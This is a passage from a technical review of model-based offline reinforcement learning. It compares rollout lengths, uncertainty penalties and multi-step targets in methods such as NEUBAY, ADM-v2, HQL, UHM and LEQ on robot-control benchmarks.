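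Long rollouts did not score best on every task. On umaze, the smallest AntMaze task, the score was 86.0 at ζ = 0.9 and 66.1 at ζ = 1.0. Fixed ten-step rollouts scored 71.8 there, also slightly better than ζ = 1.0, and almost matched the long rollouts on the version with more varied starting points. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, ζ made no real difference. On NeoRL's high-quality HalfCheetah data, the score was 80.4 at ζ = 0.99 and 68.3 at ζ = 1.0, although results at ζ = 1.0 varied widely between runs.

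AntMaze is a poor test of rollout length for two reasons. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so a better policy produces shorter rollouts. Also, the best setting on all four AntMaze datasets gave recorded steps 95% of the weight in the training loss and rollouts only 5%, so rollout length had less influence on the critic than in the locomotion tasks.

### Scores against conservative methods

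NEUBAY's average was below that of the best conservative method on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method compared |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 35.2 |
| AntMaze | 28.9 | 64.9 |

The best Adroit method uses no world model. Among conservative methods with a world model, the highest Adroit average was 28.1.

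Ni and colleagues report the best average score to date on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains are statistically significant. The largest gains include 95.5 to 106.4 on Walker2d medium and 5.0 to 14.4 on an Adroit hammer dataset. They also list a gain from 74.1 to 91.3 on an Adroit pen dataset, but this is a record only among methods with a world model, since a method without one had scored 102.8.

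The results depended on the kind of data. Ni and colleagues count how often NEUBAY was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from it:

- On low-quality data, such as recordings of random behaviour, this was the case on 5 of 11 datasets.
- On medium-quality data with moderately varied behaviour, it was the case on 5 of 7.
- On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it was the case on only 3 of 15.

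The first two results fit the bandit argument, because an agent without penalties has more to gain when the data contains few good actions or a mix of good and bad ones. On narrow data, the models are trained on little beyond one way of behaving, and averaging over them helps only if the differences between their predictions reflect what might happen outside that data.

AntMaze was the hardest case, and NEUBAY scored close to zero in its large mazes. A planner steered the robot during data collection, so the recorded paths mostly follow narrow corridors. The robot's contacts with the ground are difficult to predict, and it receives no reward until it reaches the goal.

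The scores also depend on the tuning described earlier, which was done in the real environment. For each D4RL locomotion dataset, Ni and colleagues kept the best of 15 combinations of two settings. They suggest testing candidate policies inside the learned models instead.

### Other restraints on the critic

NEUBAY has no explicit conservatism, but besides using long rollouts, it guards against overestimation with REDQ, a method that trains ten critics and uses the lower estimate from two randomly chosen ones in each target. Ni and colleagues count this as a general correction for overestimation, not as explicit conservatism, which they define as pessimism added specifically for offline learning.

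They replaced REDQ with standard soft actor-critic and concluded that REDQ's role was secondary. This test shows that the number of critics matters much less than the rollout length. Standard soft actor-critic usually takes the lower of two critics' estimates as well, so the test does not show how NEUBAY would perform without any such correction.

The two tuned settings also restrain the critic. One is the learning rate of the networks that hold the memory, which was often as low as one millionth. Ni and colleagues say such slow learning helps curb overestimation. The other is the weight of recorded steps in the training loss, which keeps the agent from relying too much on the model. NEUBAY often did poorly when this weight was only 5%, a common choice in earlier methods.

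Putting a light penalty back in while keeping the long rollouts made almost no difference to the D4RL locomotion average, which was 80.4 at a penalty strength of 0.2. A strength of 5 lowered the average to 57.4. On AntMaze, even the lightest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

A penalty helped substantially on a few datasets. The score on Hopper medium rose from 54.2 to 105.8 with a penalty strength of 0.2, and the score on Hopper random rose from 24.5 to 48.2 with a strength of 0.04. Long rollouts alone had therefore left some harmful optimism on these datasets, perhaps because the policy was exploiting errors in the models. The best strength varied by dataset, so using a penalty would add a third setting to tune.

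Using fewer models also lowered the scores, but by less than shortening the rollouts did. With five models instead of 100, the D4RL locomotion average was 65.9.

Removing the policy's memory mattered less than the bandit example would lead one to expect. The average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL, so the ability to experiment and adapt within an episode explains little of NEUBAY's success with walking robots. Ni and colleagues suggest that a single observation may be enough for the policy to identify which model it is in. But memory was essential in AntMaze, where the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without it, and on Hopper medium-replay, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2.

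### Whole episodes with ADM-v2

Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ADM-v2*, ran every rollout to the full episode length of 1,000 steps. Their world model reduces compounding error by feeding on its own predictions less often. The name stands for the second version of an "any-step dynamics model", which predicts the result of any number of actions up to a limit m:

1. An encoder turns the current state into an internal vector.
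2. The policy chooses an action, and a recurrent network uses it to update the vector.
3. A decoder turns the vector into a predicted state and reward.
4. The policy chooses its next action from the predicted state, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After m actions, the encoder starts again from the latest predicted state.

The limit m was between 2 and 6, depending on the dataset. With m = 5, the encoder takes a predicted state as input about 200 times in a 1,000-step rollout, while an ordinary model would do so at nearly every step. Park and colleagues' action chunks have a similar purpose, but they require the policy to choose ten actions at a time. In ADM-v2, the policy can choose each action using the latest predicted state, although errors in that state can still change its choice.

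Lin and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's return in the model and in reality. For an ordinary one-step model, their bound multiplies the model's error by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². For the any-step model, the factor is proportional to

1 / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^m)).

At γ = 0.99 and m = 5, this is about 2,040 instead of 10,000. The any-step bound is therefore lower if the largest error among the one-step to five-step predictions is less than 4.9 times the one-step error. Lin and colleagues found a value of m that met this kind of condition on almost all of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets.

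The model also estimates its uncertainty without an ensemble. It makes m predictions of the next state in parallel, each from a different starting state. With m = 3, it predicts the next state from the current state and one action, from the previous state and two actions, and from the state before that and three actions. It picks one of these predictions at random to continue the rollout and uses their spread as the uncertainty. On Hopper medium, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.93 with the real error over full-length rollouts, compared with 0.58 for an ensemble of one-step models.

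### Evaluating policies without a critic

Lin and colleagues also used whole-episode rollouts to estimate policies' returns without a terminal bootstrap. They tested this on 15 tasks from DOPE, a benchmark that includes policies whose returns are known. The table compares ADM-v2, whole-episode rollouts in an ensemble, and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a bootstrapped critic for each policy. Regret is the return lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one. Errors and regrets are normalised.

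| Estimate | Average error | Rank correlation with real returns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped critic | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Ensemble of one-step models | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| ADM-v2 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

Removing the bootstrap improved only one of the three measures by itself. The ensemble ranked the policies better than the critic did, but its average error and regret were slightly larger. ADM-v2 was better on all three because its predictions were more accurate. It still did poorly on some tasks, such as Walker2d with expert data, where its rank correlation was 0.15.

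The DOPE policies were not trained in these models, so this test does not show whether a policy could exploit the models' errors. To examine that, Lin and colleagues tracked returns during policy training on two medium-replay datasets. ADM-v2 was the only one of five world models whose estimated returns stayed close to the real ones. Such estimates could help choose a final policy when policies cannot be tested in the real environment.

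### Training policies on whole episodes

Lin and colleagues apply the usual uncertainty penalty to the predicted rewards and train a policy on the stored steps with soft actor-critic. Their method averaged 87.6 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets and 79.0 on the nine NeoRL datasets. The best earlier method in their comparison averaged 83.7 and 70.3, and NEUBAY averaged 80.1 and 64.7.

Whole-episode rollouts did not help the other world models. The table gives D4RL locomotion averages for methods that penalise uncertainty.

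| World model | Short rollouts | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of one-step models (MOPO) | 70.3 | 36.5 |
| First version of the any-step model | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| ADM-v2 | not reported | 87.6 |

MOPO and NEUBAY both use ensembles of one-step models, but MOPO lost almost half its score with whole-episode rollouts, while NEUBAY did well with rollouts of hundreds of steps. Unlike the whole-episode version of MOPO, NEUBAY stops a rollout when its models' predictions differ too much. NEUBAY also has many more models and a different policy and critic, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters most.

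ADM-v2 needed surprisingly little data on some tasks. It scored 102.6 with 5% of the Hopper medium dataset. On Hopper medium-replay, which is more varied and much smaller, it scored 96.6 with 10% of the data but only 12.7 with 5%.

### Very long rollouts worked best with strong penalties

Lin and colleagues also varied the rollout length and the penalty together on Hopper medium. These are some of the scores for ADM-v2:

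| Penalty strength | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 71.2 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 69.4 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 93.6 | 101.5 | 93.0 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 89.3 | 104.0 | 107.5 | 107.6 |

With the weakest penalty, scores peaked at rollouts of about 20 to 50 steps and then declined. With a penalty of 20, they kept rising up to 1,000 steps, probably because a strong penalty keeps the policy where the model is accurate, so later predictions remain useful. With a weak penalty, the policy can enter regions where the model is wrong, and a longer rollout then adds more wrong rewards to the target.

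NEUBAY's results on the same dataset agree with this. Its long rollouts scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one. On other datasets, NEUBAY's stopping rule partly replaces a penalty because it ends rollouts that reach unfamiliar states, but it does not discourage the policy from heading toward those states.

The two studies differ on how badly short rollouts fail. Ten-step rollouts on Hopper medium scored 85.7 in ADM-v2 with the weakest penalty, but only 4.8 in NEUBAY. The rollout length needed to keep training from collapsing therefore depends on the rest of the method. With one-step rollouts, ADM-v2 failed at nearly every penalty strength, as did most of the other world models.

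### Discounting or wider training?

Ni and colleagues say long rollouts help because they give less weight to the bootstrapped value at the end. But longer rollouts also train the critic on more states, which leaves fewer edge-of-reach states.

In the earlier illustration of feedback, the two effects could work together. Discounting over more steps raises the limit on the ratio of the end state's value to the start state's, from 1.01 for one step to about 13 for 256 steps. Training on a wider range of states can keep the ratio itself from growing, because it gives the critic targets for states whose values it would otherwise extrapolate.

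NEUBAY's experiments cannot separate the two effects, because changing ζ or the fixed rollout length changes both. NEUBAY's design also links them, since it trains on stored single steps and the terminal value therefore gets its low weight of γ^H only if the critic also trains on the states in between.

In ADM-v2, lengthening rollouts from one step to five raised the score on Hopper medium from about 1 to about 70, while the weight of the terminal bootstrap fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. If the error in the terminal value had stayed the same, this would have reduced its influence by only 4%. Such a large jump in score suggests that longer rollouts interrupted a feedback loop. Either effect could have done that, since a small change can stop a loop that is close to its limit.

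Three experiments described earlier come closer to separating the effects:

- In Feinberg and colleagues' test with the real simulator, longer rollouts kept helping only critics that also trained on the imagined states, although discounting was the same without that training.
- Sims and colleagues prevented a collapse by correcting only the edge-of-reach values, without any change in discounting.
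- Wissmann and colleagues' 1,000-step rollouts, which had no terminal bootstrap, made value estimates much more accurate even though the critic did not train on imagined states.

The first two results show that errors at untrained states can decide the outcome when rollouts are short. The third shows that removing the bootstrap can be enough when rollouts are very long, at least on a simple task with an accurate model. This is consistent with the weight on the critic's final value, which is still 90% after ten steps but less than 0.01% after 1,000.

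Two further experiments on D4RL could settle how much discounting and training on a wider range of states each contribute to results like NEUBAY's. The first would isolate discounting by computing explicit 256-step targets but training the critic only on recorded states. The second would start ten-step rollouts from states deep inside earlier 256-step rollouts, so the critic would train on much the same states as with long rollouts while the terminal bootstrap kept a weight of 0.90. If those ten-step rollouts scored as well as the 256-step ones, the wider range of states would be the main cause.

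## When do longer rollouts add little, and what competes with them?

The more accurate a critic is, the less a longer rollout can correct. Offline critics can have huge errors, which left plenty of room for the gains that Ni and colleagues found. Agents that keep collecting data have gained much less from longer rollouts, even with a perfect model.

### Little gain beyond five steps

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) asked in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* how much faster agents would learn with better world models. They ran rollouts in the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors, and compared the results with those from a learned ensemble of models. They trained soft actor-critic online on five control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The critic's targets used rollouts of 0, 1, 3,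 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps, where 0 is the ordinary one-step target.

Lengthening the rollouts up to five steps usually helped, but each increase helped less. Going beyond five steps neither sped up learning nor raised final returns, and on some tasks results got worse. A longer version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), reports that the largest gain in final return was about 20%, with the perfect model. The learned model brought no clear gain. On four simplified Atari games, DQN did not benefit from rollouts even in the true simulator.

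The gains ran out even with the simulator, which had no compounding error, so some other limit remains that a better model would not remove. Palenicek and colleagues note that a poor model could still hurt, but the learned models on these tasks were already good enough that perfecting them made little difference.

They also looked for the cause. Longer rollouts make the targets noisier when the policy is stochastic, and the variance rose by orders of magnitude. But longer rollouts also added little for DDPG, whose policy is deterministic, and for soft actor-critic when each target was averaged over 30 rollouts. Changing the discount factor on the pendulum task made no difference either.

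The actor's update can also use a rollout, but the gradient then has to pass back through every predicted step. Long rollouts often ruined learning when used this way. On HalfCheetah, the gradients exploded from three steps onwards, even in the true simulator. This problem is separate from overestimation, and a more accurate model does not solve it.

### Why offline agents gained more

A measurement in the 2024 version helps reconcile these results with the offline ones. At 25 points during a training run, Palenicek and colleagues used the true simulator to compute targets of every length for 10,000 recorded states and actions. The average target hardly changed with length, so they conclude that the critic's values were already close to the true returns on average.

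At γ = 0.99, 30 steps of correct rewards remove 26% of an overestimate that is the same in every state. The correction is about 0.5 for a critic that is 2 too high and 52 for one that is 200 too high, so a large overestimate across all states should have shown up in the averages. Errors of opposite signs in different states could still have cancelled out.

New experience keeps an online critic's error small, so a rollout has little to correct. An offline critic gets no new experience to correct its errors. Online learning speed also depends on factors such as which states the agent has visited and how quickly the actor improves.

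The online experiments stopped at 30 steps because longer rollouts took too much computing time. At γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate still has a weight of about 0.74 after 30 steps, so these results provide little evidence about rollouts of hundreds of steps.

The critics also trained only on the recorded states where rollouts began. Feinberg and colleagues found that longer rollouts eventually hurt such critics even with a perfect model, because the end states were unfamiliar. This may partly explain why longer rollouts sometimes did worse here. Palenicek and colleagues left out methods that store rollout steps as training data because they considered it obvious that these benefit from a perfect model. That benefit is not guaranteed offline, as the collapse that Sims and colleagues observed in the true simulator shows.

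### Correcting an online critic with one-step predictions

Fresh data can be slow to correct a critic, especially if the agent trains heavily on the data it already has. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk, with 1, 8 or 16 updates per environment step. Overestimation grew with the number of updates, even though TD3 uses the lower of two critics' values. New data kept the values from diverging completely, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

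To find the source, they held out 5% of the transitions from training, reset the simulator to those states and let the current policy act. The critic's one-step error was larger for the policy's actions than for the held-out recorded actions. So online critics also have trouble with out-of-sample actions, which arise because the current policy would act differently in states that an older policy visited.

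MAD-TD replaces 5% of each training batch with single-step model rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded state, the current policy chooses an action, and the model predicts the reward and next state. Adding this data removed the early overestimation on all the dog and humanoid tasks, the hardest in the benchmark. On the dog tasks, performance stagnated or fell with more updates when the critic trained without model data, but held steady or improved when the data was included.

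The benefit disappeared when Voelcker and colleagues used random actions instead of the policy's own, so extra data alone was not enough. Smaller models helped less, although one with only 64 units per hidden layer still helped somewhat.

Discounting cannot explain this success, because a one-step rollout still weights the critic's estimate by γ. The critic now trained on the actions whose values enter its targets, which supports the view that wider training accounts for much of the benefit of rollouts, at least online. The same approach can fail offline, where the critic may still not be trained on the states in which short rollouts end.

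### Recorded rewards instead of predicted ones

A multi-step target can add up n consecutive real rewards from a log before it uses the critic, with no model and almost no extra computation. Park and colleagues, who ran the original combination-lock test, also tested this on four hard robotics tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. Standard offline methods often stopped improving well below full success, and using networks with up to 591 million parameters did not solve the problem. Multi-step returns raised final performance on many of the tasks and let the agents benefit more from additional data.

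The drawback is that the rewards follow the old policy's actions. The advantage of an action measures how much this matters:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the average value when π chooses the action. A recorded action that is worse than the policy's own choice has a negative advantage.

Xu and colleagues show that, without discounting, an n-step target differs from the true value by the sum of the advantages of the recorded actions after the first, plus the critic's error at the end. The sum excludes the first action because the target estimates the value of taking that action. If the new policy is nearly optimal, none of the advantages is positive, so their sum biases the target downward. With an average advantage of −0.1, the 19 later actions lower a 20-step target by 1.9. This bias can account for part of the reduction in overestimation from using recorded returns.

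For a task of T steps, they derive an approximate formula for the typical error at the start:

(error)² ≈ (T/n) × loss + (1 − 1/n)² T² A².

Here the loss is the mean squared error in fitting the n-step targets, and A is the average advantage of the recorded actions that the targets include. Longer targets shrink the first term because fewer fitting errors add up between the end of the task and its start. They increase the second term because they follow more recorded actions. With T = 1,000 and a loss of 0.01 for every n, the formula gives these errors:

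| Steps n in each target | A = 0 | A = −0.001 | A = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

If the recorded actions are nearly as good as the policy's, 100-step targets are the best of the three, but one-step targets are best if the recorded actions are worse by an average of 0.01 each. The formula assumes that the fitting errors have random signs, and one-step targets would look worse if those errors were mostly positive.

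An established method called Retrace limits the bias by giving less weight to actions that the new policy is less likely to take. For each recorded action, it multiplies the weight of what follows by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, capped at 1. If this ratio is 0.8 for ten actions in a row, the weight falls to 11%.

In the online experiments of Palenicek and colleagues, Retrace needed about as much data as rollouts in the learned model, and it ran up to 15 times faster than five-step rollouts. But Retrace requires action probabilities, and many recent policies are generative models that can produce actions without giving their probabilities.

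### Following only the better recorded actions

Xu and colleagues' method, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), decides separately for each recorded action whether a target should follow it:

1. A generative model learns to produce actions like those in the dataset.
2. At each recorded state, it proposes N actions, and the critic values them and the recorded action.
3. If the recorded action's value is at least as high as that of every proposal, the target continues through it. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses the critic's value for the policy's own choice.

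In symbols, the target for step t is

Y_t = r_t + γ V(s_(t+1)) + γ c_(t+1) [Y_(t+1) − Q(s_(t+1), a_(t+1))],

where r_t is the recorded reward, V is the critic's value for the policy's choice, and c is 1 if the recorded action passes the test and 0 if it fails. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the critic values both the policy's choice and the recorded action at 10, while the recorded continuation gives a target of 8. The new target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 if the action fails and 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 if it passes.

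Xu and colleagues evaluated HQL on six environments from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks with rare rewards. Each agent trained for a million steps offline and then a million online. By the end, HQL averaged a 74% success rate, compared with 49% for fixed eight-step targets, the best of three simpler alternatives. The alternative that used the same 16-step windows without HQL's test did worst. HQL was at only 40% after the offline phase, so much of its final success came with online training.

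About 77% of HQL's targets used one step, 17% used two, and 6% used three or more. None used more than six of the 16 available steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that HQL helps by choosing which targets to extend, and that extending them far matters little.

Chance alone would produce similar lengths. With N = 4, if the recorded action were no different from the four proposals, it would have the highest value one time in five. That would give 80% one-step targets, 16% two-step and 4% longer. A gate that opens at random one time in five would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of actions.

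A second version of HQL treats 25 actions as one block and lets a target cover up to eight blocks, or 200 steps. On eight robot-arm tasks lasting up to 5,000 steps, it reached 82% success, compared with 53% for fixed 100-step targets and 46% for fixed 200-step targets. Each task was run only once, but the fixed 200-step targets did worse than the 100-step ones on seven of the eight tasks, as expected from the error formula. With γ = 0.9999, the critic keeps 98% of its weight after 200 steps, so its lower weight explains almost none of the benefit of longer targets. They help here because fewer bootstraps lie between the goal and the start.

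HQL's main weakness is that its test relies on the critic's ranking. If the critic overvalues one of the proposals, the target stops at a good recorded action and may include the inflated value. Drawing the proposals from a model of the recorded behaviour limits this risk but keeps the policy close to the data.

### Predicting a distant state directly

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* replaces the recorded actions with predictions of the states the current policy would reach. Its model, UHM, takes a state, an action and a number n, and generates a state that the policy might reach n steps later. The target combines the predicted reward and the critic's value at that state, weighted so that the target equals a multi-step return on average. Computing the target takes one prediction, however large n is.

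The log has no examples of where a new policy would be after n steps, so the model learns these predictions partly from its own output. Its training target for n + 1 steps combines one recorded step, the policy's next action, and the model's own n-step prediction from there. The world model is therefore bootstrapping too, and errors in short predictions can spread to longer ones. For this reason, training starts with small n and increases it gradually. With the published settings, the largest n is about 8 on standard tasks and 16 on longer ones.

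Recorded actions also still influence UHM. During training, it takes the next action from the dataset 30% of the time, to keep its predictions close to familiar states.

The paper compares several ways of computing multi-step targets, keeping the other design choices as similar as possible. The table gives average percentage success rates on OGBench tasks. The noisy tasks use datasets with highly suboptimal actions.

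| Source of the target | 50 standard tasks | 25 noisy tasks | 25 long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded step | 35 | 23 | 5 |
| Many recorded steps | 52 | 23 | 13 |
| Chained one-step predictions | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| Direct predictions (UHM) | 55 | 39 | 22 |

Recorded sequences helped considerably on the standard tasks but brought no average gain on the noisy ones, where model predictions did better. Direct predictions did better than chained ones on the long tasks. But in the largest humanoid maze, recorded sequences succeeded 46% of the time and UHM only 10%, probably because the body and the maze were too hard to model accurately. Real data can therefore work better than predictions from a poor model, even if the data are biased and the predictions are not.

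### Ten-step rollouts with a pessimistic estimate

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2025) uses ordinary ten-step model rollouts and makes the value estimate pessimistic. Its method, LEQ, replaces the average of the possible returns with a lower expectile. The τ-expectile of a set of returns is the number y that minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances to them, where returns below y have weight 1 − τ and returns above y have weight τ. At τ = 0.5, it is the average.

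Suppose half the rollouts from a state return 0 and half return 100. The average is 50, but the 0.1-expectile is 10, because 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90. If all the rollouts return 50, the expectile is also 50. LEQ lowers a value only where the sampled returns differ, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty, but it also cannot correct an error that all the rollouts share.

LEQ was designed with AntMaze in mind, where the only reward comes at the goal and penalties work badly. Suppose the goal pays 1 and is 500 steps away. At γ = 0.997, the state's value is about 0.22, and moving one step closer raises it by only 0.0007, so a slightly larger penalty on the correct step is enough to make the agent prefer another direction. At γ = 0.99, the gain from one step is ten times smaller.

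LEQ averages 64.9 on the six D4RL AntMaze datasets, far above NEUBAY's 28.9 with much longer rollouts. Park and Lee also tested two datasets from a larger maze and changed parts of the method one or two at a time. These are the averages over all eight datasets:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| LEQ | 57.7 |
| One-step targets | 46.7 |
| Ten-step targets only | 36.3 |
| MOBILE's uncertainty penalty instead of the lower expectile | 42.4 |

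LEQ's targets are weighted averages over all rollout lengths up to ten steps, which worked better than using only the shortest or only the longest length. In a separate comparison, maximum lengths of 5, 10 and 15 steps gave average scores of 50.6, 58.8 and 46.4. At 15 steps, the agent never reached the goal in the largest maze. Park and Lee attribute the lower scores at this length to growing model error.

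Much of the success came from the recorded data. Park and Lee's version of MOBILE averaged only 1.8 even with several of LEQ's technical improvements. Raising the weight of recorded steps in the critic's loss from 5% to 75% increased the average to 26.6, and adding a higher discount factor and longer rollouts increased it to 35.7. Ni and colleagues also found that AntMaze needed a large share of recorded data, so that share may matter as much there as the form of pessimism.

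LEQ still depends on its model. In the medium-sized maze, every learned model wrongly predicted that the robot could pass through certain walls, and the agent planned shortcuts through them. LEQ also had access to the true rule for when an episode ends in these experiments, and its average score fell from 57.7 to 29.1 when it used a learned rule instead.

### Which remedy suits which conditions

No study compares all of these remedies on the same tasks, so the table combines results from separate experiments. Several of the conditions in the table can hold at once.

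| Condition | Remedy the evidence favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning, critic already close to the real returns | Rollouts of up to about five steps, or Retrace if the action probabilities are available | Palenicek and colleagues found little gain from longer rollouts |
| Online learning, many updates per new step | A small share of one-step predictions with the current policy's actions | Voelcker and colleagues removed early overestimation with 5% model data |
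| Offline, varied data and frequent rewards | Rollouts of hundreds of steps that stop when the model is unusually uncertain | Ni and colleagues did best on varied, medium-quality data |
| Offline, narrow data, model accurate over long rollouts | Whole-episode rollouts with a strong uncertainty penalty | Lin and colleagues' results on Hopper medium |
| Offline, model reliable for only a few steps | Short rollouts with a pessimistic value at the end | Sims and colleagues prevented the collapse with more critics |
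| Offline, rare rewards | Rollouts of about ten steps, a lower expectile and mostly recorded data, without penalties on the rewards | Park and Lee on AntMaze |
| Good recorded actions, environment hard to model | Multi-step returns from the log | The largest humanoid maze in the UHM experiments |
| Recorded actions of mixed or poor quality | A test for each recorded action, or direct predictions of the policy's future states | Xu and colleagues, and the noisy tasks in the UHM experiments |
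| Discount factor very close to 1 | Multi-step targets over blocks of actions, to reduce the number of bootstraps | Xu and colleagues at γ = 0.9999, where halving the critic's weight would take about 6,900 steps |
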